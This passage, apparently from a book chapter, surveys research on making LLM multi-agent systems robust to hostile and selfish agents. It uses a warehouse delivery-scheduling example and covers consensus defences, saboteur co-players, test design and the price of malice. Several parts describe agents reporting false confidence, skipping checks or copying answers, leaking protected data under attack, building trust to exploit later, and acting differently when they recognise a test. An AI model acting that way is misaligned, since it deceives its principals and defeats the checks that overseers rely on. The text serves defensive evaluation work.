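Researchers have tried to extend Byzantine fault tolerance to such answers by having language models judge them. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025), each agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group then picks the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. One version uses the confidence that agents report, and another estimates it from the model's internal activity. With the second version, groups of seven agents, six of them "Byzantine", gave the right joint answer every time.

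This result does not overturn the one-third bound. The six agents ran on a weaker model that answered as well as it could, and the test used only ten questions per task, chosen to separate strong models from weak ones. A hostile agent can claim to be certain, and one liar that reports 1.0 beats three honest agents with an average confidence of 0.9. Reading the confidence from inside the model would prevent this, but the firms would have to give their rivals access to their models' internals.

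*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* tested the method against agents that report false confidence, and proposed an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus. It works in rounds:

1. Each agent sends its current answer to its neighbours.
2. Each agent scores the answers it receives, as well as its own, and ignores any confidence the senders report.
3. It discards the lowest-scoring answers, up to a fixed number, but only those it scored below its own.
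4. It revises its answer in light of the rest.

In one test, four agents running on GPT-5.6-sol worked on competition mathematics alongside three adversarial agents. On their own, the four solved every problem. After six rounds with the confidence-based method, the majority of the four was right on only 10.0% of the problems. Under Self-Anchored Consensus the figure was 93.3%, still slightly worse than working alone. Discussion was more useful for weak agents. On another set of mathematics problems, it raised the accuracy of small Qwen models from about 43% to between 55% and 60%. The method depends on agents recognising good answers, and an overconfident agent may discard correct ones.

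*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents each write an answer and separate evaluator agents score every answer on five criteria, such as factual errors and logical consistency. The system combines each answer's scores by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' scores. This limits how far a minority of false scores can move the result. The system then selects the answer with the best combined score.

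On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs chose 71 correct answers, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems that vote on a leader's proposal. The comparison favors DecentLLMs because the researchers did not run the other two systems and instead assumed that the leader always proposes an answer just good enough to pass the vote. In a separate example with eight honest evaluators, DecentLLMs chose a correct answer with up to six Byzantine evaluators but not with seven. The honest evaluators also made mistakes, which helped give one wrong answer a combined score of 83.0 and a correct one only 55.6.

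*Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification* (Luo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents STAR, a defence that uses a language model to look for false sentences in each agent's message and give a confidence for each finding. If the total for an agent exceeds a threshold, STAR corrects its false sentences before the next round and excludes it from the final vote. The paper tests STAR on groups of five agents, two of them malicious, using three models and three sets of 400 questions. On average, STAR raised the share of correct joint answers from 33% to 70% and roughly doubled the number of tokens used. Removing the corrections reduced accuracy more than letting suspicious agents vote did.

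STAR's detection accuracy was above 70% in every setting, but not perfect. The defence also gives the checking model power over what agents read and which agents may vote. The firms would have to trust whoever runs that model, and if the model shares the agents' misconceptions, it may wrongly change a true statement.

### Agents that skip the checking

None of these four methods considers selfish agents; their agents are honest, weak or hostile, and the honest ones do all the work the method requires. That work is substantial. For example, Self-Anchored Consensus takes n(1 + 2T) model calls with n agents and T rounds, so seven agents and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. In DecentLLMs, a selfish evaluator could submit plausible scores without reading the answers. The geometric median limits each evaluator's influence, so skipping the work would rarely change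 the result, and nobody could prove that the evaluator had skipped it.

The vote on the steel delivery shows how much damage this can do. Suppose none of the five agents is Byzantine, a correct joint answer is worth 10 to each firm, and investigating the strike costs an agent 1. An agent that investigates is wrong 20% of the time, and one that guesses is wrong 50% of the time. If the other four investigate, the fifth agent's vote decides the result only when they split two against two, which happens 15.4% of the time. Investigating therefore raises the chance of a correct joint answer by

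0.154 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 4.6 percentage points,

which is worth 0.46. The agent saves 1 by guessing, so it guesses.

The others face similar calculations, and in equilibrium two agents investigate while three guess. The majority is then wrong 27.5% of the time, more often than a single agent that investigates (20%), even though every firm wants the answer to be right.

A selfish agent might also copy another agent's answer during the discussion. If three agents copy a fourth, all four votes are right or wrong together, so selfishness can produce the same shared errors as using one model for every agent. A reward for voting with the majority would make this worse, because copying is the easiest way to earn it.

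As a remedy, the designer could adapt the trap blocks of Reynouard and colleagues by mixing in questions whose answers it already knows, collecting the answers privately, and fining the agents that get them wrong. If one question in 20 is a trap, the fine has to be about 38 to make investigating worthwhile when all the other agents investigate. But an agent that investigates the strike can still be wrong, unlike a member that checks a block, so honest agents would pay about 0.4 per question in fines on average. Paying agents 38 for each correct answer to a trap creates the same incentive without punishing honest mistakes.

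## Testing agents and protocols in mixed populations

Trap questions about the steel delivery deter guessing only if the agents respond to fines and rewards as the designer predicts. The designer can check such predictions by running the protocol with different mixtures of honest, selfish and Byzantine agents. These tests can reveal that real agents violate an assumption on which a proof depends, but they cannot replace the proof. If 300 runs with a Byzantine agent produce no double booking, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%, and a cleverer Byzantine agent might cause one in every run.

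### Start with a claim that a test could refute

"The agents cooperate well" is too vague to test. For the seven purchasing agents, the designer could write down three precise claims, each for groups with at most two Byzantine agents:

1. No slot goes to two trucks.
2. Every proper request gets a booking within a day.
3. No firm earns more by having its agent skip checks, however many of the other agents are selfish.

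One double booking refutes the first claim. The second is a liveness claim, so a test can refute it only if it includes a deadline. To test the third, the designer runs the same group of agents twice, changing only one agent's strategy between runs, and compares that agent's payoffs. If two firms might collude, the designer also has to test changing two agents' strategies at once.

Tests of single agents are not enough to support any of these claims. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn that safe agents do not necessarily form a safe group. They are writing about agents that one organisation controls, and agents with different owners have more reasons to work against each other.

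### Choosing the population compositions

A population composition is the number of participants of each kind. Ten agents with no Byzantine ones among them can include zero to ten honest agents, which makes 11 compositions. With one Byzantine agent there are 10, with two there are 9, and so on, for a total of 66. In general, n agents of three kinds have (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 possible compositions. Seven agents have 36, of which 21 include at most two Byzantine agents.

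Testing every composition thoroughly would take too many runs. With 20 runs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 385 runs, or more than 25,000 for all 66 compositions. The designer can instead test:

- all honest agents, to see if the protocol works at all, and all selfish agents
- one selfish agent among honest ones, and one honest agent among selfish ones
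- t Byzantine agents, with few and with many selfish agents, and then t + 1, to see how the protocol fails
- a random sample from the mix that the designer expects in use
- extra compositions wherever two neighbouring results differ sharply.

A small change in a population's mix of agents can change results sharply. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* tested groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256 agents in three games. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies in words, some "Collective" and some "Selfish", and then turn them into programs. The programs needed no further model calls, so the researchers could run 200 groups for each mix they tested.

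In a public goods game, welfare in groups with Claude's or GPT's strategies collapsed when the share of Collective strategies fell to about 40%. Gemini's strategies did well even when all of them were Selfish. In a shared-resource game, they did well in groups of four whatever the mix of Collective and Selfish strategies, but in groups of 64, even all-Collective groups achieved only half the possible welfare. A designer who tests four agents therefore can't assume that the result holds for 64, or for another model.

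Compositions can also change over time. In a further simulation, users copied the model and attitude of more successful users. Welfare ended up far lower in large groups, as a share of the possible range:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 15% |

The researchers suggest that small groups sometimes consist entirely of Collective strategies by chance, and that others then copy them because they do well. Such groups hardly ever form among 64 agents. The study had no Byzantine agents, so it did not test whether a few of them would prevent this recovery.

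### Combining the expected mix with the worst case

Suppose each of the seven purchasing agents independently has a 10% chance of being Byzantine. The designer compares two protocols by what an honest agent earns per week:

| Byzantine agents | Probability | Protocol A | Protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8% | 10 | 8 |
| One | 37.2% | 9 | 8 |
| Two | 12.4% | 2 | 7 |
| Three or more | 2.6% | 0 | 0 |

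Protocol A has the higher expected payoff, 8.4 to B's 7.7. But with two Byzantine agents, which both protocols are supposed to tolerate, honest agents earn 7 under B but only 2 under A. A sensible rule is to set a minimum payoff for the worst case within the limit t, then choose the protocol with the highest expected payoff among those that meet it. With a minimum of 5, the designer would choose B.

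The probabilities in the table assume that agents fail independently. If three of the agents run on one model and have a 10% chance of failing together, the probability of three or more Byzantine agents is at least 10% instead of 2.6%. The worst case within the limit does not depend on these probabilities, which is another reason to report it separately.

### Building credible co-players

A test is informative only if its greedy agents are really greedy and its saboteurs can do damage. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) includes both kinds of agent in a negotiation about a construction project. Six parties choose among 720 possible deals. Each has secret scores for the options and a minimum total it will accept. After 24 rounds, the leading party makes a final proposal, which normally succeeds if at least five parties reach their minimum,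 including the leader and the party that provides the budget.

The researchers told compromising agents to prefer any acceptable deal to none, and greedy agents to maximise their own score while still aiming for a deal. They told the saboteur that it would score the most points if the talks failed, and suggested that it isolate one party by pushing for deals that party would oppose.

Abdelnabi and colleagues then checked whether the instructions had worked. For each deal an agent proposed, they calculated that agent's score and the average score of all six parties. With GPT-4, the greedy agent proposed deals that were better for itself and still fairly good for the group, while the saboteur proposed deals that were good for itself but bad for the group. GPT-3.5 failed to turn the same instructions into suitable proposals, so it would not have worked as a saboteur in a test.

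Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiment with two other models. These are the shares of games that ended in a successful deal, with the original results for GPT-4:

| Line-up | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compromising | 81% | 55% | 85% |
| One greedy party, not the leader | 57% | 80% | 95% |
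| Greedy leader | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| Two greedy parties | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Saboteur that picks its own target | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned target | 58% | 70% | 85% |

With GPT-4o mini, groups with bad agents seemed to reach more deals. Each figure comes from only 20 games, so the rise from 55% to 80% could be due to chance, but the rises to 90% and 95% are probably real. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other parties made concessions earlier when they faced a greedy one. More deals do not necessarily mean less harm, because in the original study the final deal sometimes over-rewarded the greedy agent at the expense of others.

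The table also shows that a composition needs to specify each agent's seat. A greedy leader reduced success with all three models, whereas one greedy party in another seat reduced it only with GPT-4. In the warehouse, the agent proposing a booking may similarly be able to do more damage than the others.

The saboteur that picked its own target was not a strong attacker. Abdelnabi and colleagues observed that it proposed deals that were clearly against the majority's interests, and that the other agents often sided with the majority. Designers should therefore test against several Byzantine strategies, such as staying silent, sending conflicting messages, lying plausibly and behaving well until triggered. They can also let an attacking model revise its plan after each failed attempt, and should report how many attempts it had.

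Selfish and honest co-players need checks too. Before the main test, the designer can offer each selfish agent one deviation that clearly benefits it and one that clearly doesn't. An agent that can't tell them apart isn't selfish in the BAR model's sense. Labeling an agent as cooperative also doesn't guarantee that it will cooperate. In the study of large groups, Gemini's Collective strategies for the public goods game cooperated in only 39% of the situations tested, compared with 68% for Claude's and 67% for GPT's.

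Simple programs make useful comparisons because the designer knows exactly what they do. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues wrote one for the negotiation. In it, each party takes the current deal and improves one issue at a time, in random order, until the deal meets that party's minimum. Across four games, the program reached successful deals in 63% to 83% of runs, while GPT-4o mini did so in 15% to 55%. GPT-4o mini may have been unable to find the deals, so its failures are weak evidence that it was unwilling to cooperate.

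### Keeping some co-players unseen

If the designer adjusts a protocol until it works with a particular set of co-players, it may work only with them. Researchers who train agents by trial and error faced this problem before language-model agents became common. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) separates the environment, which it calls the substrate, from the background population, the other agents in it. The agents under test may train in the substrate but meet the background population only in the final test. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) typically mixes these unfamiliar agents with familiar ones from the group under test.

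*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that applied this design to language models. The agents had to haggle over fruit prices, agree on a pub, organise a strike, form an alliance between two villages, and play small games in a reality show. All 25 teams used the same small model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, and wrote the surrounding software for memory and reasoning.

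The contest tested agents in two kinds of population. In resident scenarios, most participants were copies of the agent under test, which showed how stable its cooperation was when a minority behaved differently. In visitor scenarios, the agent joined a majority of other agents and had to adapt to their conventions. The warehouse needs both tests because a firm may run the same agent as most other firms or bring a new one into an established group.

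The teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final scores came from unseen ones. The agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest). Only five did significantly better than a simple "rational" agent that the organisers used for comparison. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour.

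Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher in the practice phase. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the low final scores may reflect overfitting to the practice scenarios more than the model's limits. The model is also far weaker than current ones. Most of the background agents were willing to cooperate, so the contest was a better test of adapting to strangers than of resisting Byzantine participants.

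For the delivery schedule, the designer could ask someone else to write at least one selfish and one Byzantine strategy, and not look at either until the protocol is final. If testing reveals a flaw and the designer fixes it, the next test needs new strategies.

### Why an average misleads

Suppose ten honest agents earn 6 each. In another composition, six honest agents earn 4 each, three selfish agents earn 9 each and one Byzantine agent earns 9. The average is the same:

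(6 × 4 + 3 × 9 + 1 × 9)/10 = 6.

Yet the honest agents now earn a third less, and the others have gained exactly what the honest agents lost. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues use the lowest payoff and the product of all payoffs alongside the total. In this example, the lowest payoff drops from 6 to 4, which reveals the loss. The product is less sensitive, since its tenth root, which is on the scale of a single payoff, drops only from 6 to 5.5. Any summary that counts the attacker's earnings as a benefit can hide harm to the other participants.

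Four measures show the harm more clearly:

- **Honest agents' payoff.** The designer reports the average and the lowest payoff among honest agents for each composition.
- **Gain from deviating.** This is the change in one agent's payoff when it stops following the protocol and nobody else changes strategy. In the example, selfish agents earn 5 more than honest ones, but this is not the gain from deviating. Suppose that with seven honest, two selfish and one Byzantine agent, the honest ones earn 4.5. An honest agent that turns selfish then goes from 4.5 to 9, so it gains 4.5.
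- **Damage per added Byzantine agent.** This is the drop in honest agents' payoff when a Byzantine agent replaces an honest one. Part of the drop may occur simply because the group has lost a worker. If the payoff falls from 6 to 5.5 when an agent is absent and to 4 when it is Byzantine, its hostile behaviour accounts for 1.5 of the 2 points.
- **Recovery.** The designer removes the Byzantine agent and measures how long the honest agents' payoff takes to return to, say, 90% of its earlier level. Runs that never recover need a separate count, because otherwise the average covers only the runs that went well.

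Payoffs do not capture every kind of harm. *Terrarium* (Nakamura, Kumar et al., 2025) presents a testbed in which agents with private information work towards a shared goal, such as scheduling meetings. It logs every message, and the researchers can calculate the best and worst possible results. In a test with ten agents on GPT-4.1-mini, the score fell from 81.8 to 81.7 out of 100 with one adversarial agent, and to 79.1 when false messages were inserted from outside three times. Scores varied by several points between runs, so neither drop is strong evidence of damage.

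Nakamura and colleagues call the effect of a single adversarial agent on the system's alignment relatively weak. They also conclude at one point that one such agent is enough to misalign the whole system, but their figures do not support this. Other attacks succeeded completely. One got an agent to reveal, with full accuracy, private information that it had instructions to protect. Another flooded the agents with text, causing the system to fail in all 30 runs. A designer who measured only schedule quality would have judged the group safe.

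An agent's conduct during a test may also look better than its reasoning. In *M3-BENCH*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) scored actions, written reasoning and messages separately in 24 games. They warn that an agent can cooperate while reasoning opportunistically, for example by building trust to exploit later. In the hardest games, DeepSeek-V3.2 Speciale scored 94 for reasoning but 58 for communication. However, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the reasoning and was also one of the models tested, and written reasoning does not always reveal why a model acted. Designers can use such scores to decide what to examine more closely, but not to prove intent.

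### The price of malice

Theorists measure the damage from hostile participants with a ratio called the price of malice, which Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006) introduced in *When Selfish Meets Evil*. It is based on Nash equilibria, with each selfish participant minimising the cost it expects to bear. Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, writes out the formulas. With b malicious participants,

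R(b) = highest total cost in any equilibrium / lowest possible total cost,

and

price of malice = R(b)/R(0).

The designer uses the highest value of each R across all versions of the game. R(0) is the price of anarchy, which measures the damage from selfishness alone. The totals include only the selfish participants' costs, so a malicious participant cannot raise the price just by harming itself.

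Moscibroda and colleagues applied the ratio to a game about computer viruses. Each computer's owner can pay 1 for protection. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected one it can reach through other unprotected ones, and each infection costs its owner L. Malicious owners falsely claim to have protection.

They analysed computers in a grid, but the costs are easier to calculate for a ring of 110. If L is 11, an owner in an unprotected stretch of k computers has an expected infection cost of 11 × k/110 = k/10. In one equilibrium, every eleventh computer has protection, which leaves stretches of ten. Each unprotected owner expects a cost of 1, so it gains nothing by paying 1 for protection. A protected owner that gave up protection would join two stretches into one of 21 and expect a cost of 2.1, so it stays protected. The total cost is 110.

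Now suppose one of the ten apparently protected owners is malicious, and nobody suspects it. The two stretches on either side of it become one stretch of 21 owners, and the 20 selfish owners there each have an expected cost of 2.1 instead of 1. The total rises to 131.

If everyone knows that there is one malicious owner but not who it is, cautious owners prepare for the worst. In one equilibrium, 20 owners claim to have protection, which leaves alternating stretches of four and five. An unprotected owner knows that one false claim could join its stretch to the next and make a stretch of ten, so it sees a worst-case cost of 1 and again gains nothing by buying protection. The outcome is much better than before:

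| Situation | Owners with real protection | Total cost to selfish owners |
|---|---|---|
| No malicious owner | 10 | 110 |
| One malicious owner, whom nobody suspects | 9 | 131 |
| One malicious owner, and everyone fears the worst | 19 | 65 |

Selfish owners buy too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours. Fear of a false claim helps by giving them a selfish reason to buy more.

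For the grid, Moscibroda and colleagues showed that if nobody suspects anything and b is small compared with L, the price of malice grows in proportion to

1 + b²/L + b³/(sL),

where s is the number of selfish owners. If the owners know b and prepare for the worst, the price can fall below 1, which means that the threat of malice lowers costs. The authors call the inverse of the price the fear factor, and prove that it cannot exceed 48/√π, or about 27. This is only an upper limit, and they do not show that any network comes close to it.

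*Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) finds the same effect outside the virus setting. In some games where players compete for shared resources such as roads, adding malicious players can lower the cost of the worst equilibrium. Schmid's 2007 talk, *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems*, advises designers to use incentives when the price of anarchy is high and protection such as logins when the price of malice is high. It also suggests making use of malicious participants when the price of malice is below 1.

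In the delivery schedule, a designer can make agents fear sabotage without adding real saboteurs. Reynouard and colleagues recommend occasionally planting false bookings, which gives agents a reason to check every booking. General warnings are riskier, because agents reached agreement more slowly and less often when Berdoz and colleagues told them that some of the others might be Byzantine.

An experiment can measure the ratio between observed costs with and without Byzantine agents. This ratio is not a direct measure of the price of malice, which compares the worst equilibria, because the agents may not reach those equilibria. The designer should measure the ratio twice, once with agents that know about the threat and once with agents that don't.

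### Do the results carry over to real use?

Critics of tests with simulated dilemmas doubt that they predict how agents will behave in real deployments. Games such as the prisoner's dilemma leave out most of what matters in a real negotiation. More realistic games are harder to interpret, because an agent may fail for reasons unrelated to its willingness to cooperate. In the negotiation games, for example, Mistral-Small succeeded in 80% of runs in the original game and in none in another, while Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in 85% and 80%, respectively. Neither game alone reliably ranks the two models.

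Agents are also sensitive to wording that does not affect their incentives, and they may have seen the classic games in their training data. When Carrasco Pollo and colleagues varied which reasoning steps the prompt asked for, GPT-4o mini's success rate ranged from 5% to 65%, while Qwen's ranged from 80% to 95%. A designer should therefore repeat each important test with several wordings and use realistic bookings rather than a textbook game.

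Weak strategic skill can make agents seem safer than they are. An agent that has not noticed it would gain by skipping a check may start skipping it after a model update. This is now less of a concern in simple games. Tewolde reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off dilemmas, and cites work in which models optimised for reasoning cooperated less. It still matters in complicated protocols, where the designer can ask an agent to calculate what it would gain by deviating. If the agent gets the answer wrong, its compliance is not evidence that the incentives work.

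The hardest problem to fix is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it. Simulated villages and fish stocks are easy to recognise as tests. A purchasing agent is less likely to notice a few test bookings among its real ones, but no test can rule out that it will, and an agent that knows about test bookings may suspect every odd request.

Researchers can measure properties of individual agents instead of simulating whole groups. These properties include how willing an agent is to help others against its own interests, how well it predicts what others will do, how reliably it has kept promises when breaking them would have benefited it, how much it respects norms, and how easily others can exploit it. Researchers first establish how a property affects group outcomes, then measure how strongly a given agent has it. Using many different tasks for each property reduces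 the influence of any one framing and may make the tests harder for agents to recognise.

This would help the designer to choose and diagnose agents. If purchasing agents often break costly promises, for example, the designer can strengthen the penalties before running hundreds of group tests. But properties measured in isolation may not predict behaviour in a group. Vaid's agents rarely cheated alone but nearly always did after seeing another agent's cheating accepted. Measuring an agent's average honesty would not have revealed this, although testing its response to a colleague's cheating might have. The properties of a normal agent also don't predict what it will do after an attacker takes control of it.

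The two approaches work best together. The designer can measure the properties, use them to predict how the group will behave with each mix of participants, and then simulate the group to check the prediction. If the prediction fails, either the list of properties is incomplete or the simulation differs from the property tests in an important way.

Reid and colleagues similarly recommend combining several kinds of evidence and increasing the possible harm in stages. The seven firms could begin with simulated bookings, then let the agents propose schedules that a human dispatcher may ignore, and finally let them control a few low-value slots. The firms would compare each stage's results with those of the previous stage before continuing.

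### What to publish

AI companies publish model cards that describe what a model is for, how they tested it and where it falls short. Tewolde proposes similar mechanism cards for the rules and services that help agents cooperate. Each card would list what the mechanism requires, its formal guarantees, the version tested, its measured performance and any safety failures. Adding the composition of the test groups makes the format suitable for mixed populations. A card for the delivery schedule could contain the following:

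| Entry | Contents for the delivery schedule |
|---|---|
| Requirements | One key per firm, signed supplier confirmations and an operator that controls admission |
| Guarantees | No double bookings with seven agents if at most two are Byzantine and honest agents sign one booking per slot |
| Assumptions | What the firms want, how many may collude, and which agents share a model or vendor |
| Version tested | Models, prompts, tools, software version and test dates |
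| Co-players | How each kind behaves, the checks that confirmed this, and which strategies the designer had not seen |
| Results | For each composition: number of runs, honest agents' average and lowest payoff, gain from deviating, damage, recovery and margins of error |
| Failures | Every double booking, leak and breakdown, including those in runs that the averages leave out |
| Costs | Model calls, delays, deposits and effects on people outside the group |

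The test software needs to be public too. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original negotiation software lowered the leader's minimum score by 10 points when evaluating deals. It also counted an earlier valid proposal if the leader's final one was invalid. Both errors could make the agents look more successful than they were, and readers could not have discovered them from the success rates alone.

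A card is valid only while the tested version is in use. If one firm switches its agent to a new model, the group should at least repeat the tests of single deviations and of the compositions at the limit t. If two firms switch to the same model, the group also has to reconsider t.

Tewolde adds that an evaluation should identify who benefits from the cooperation and who loses from it. The seven firms would get high payoffs if their agents learned to push all waiting time onto the hauliers, so the card should also report how long the trucks wait.
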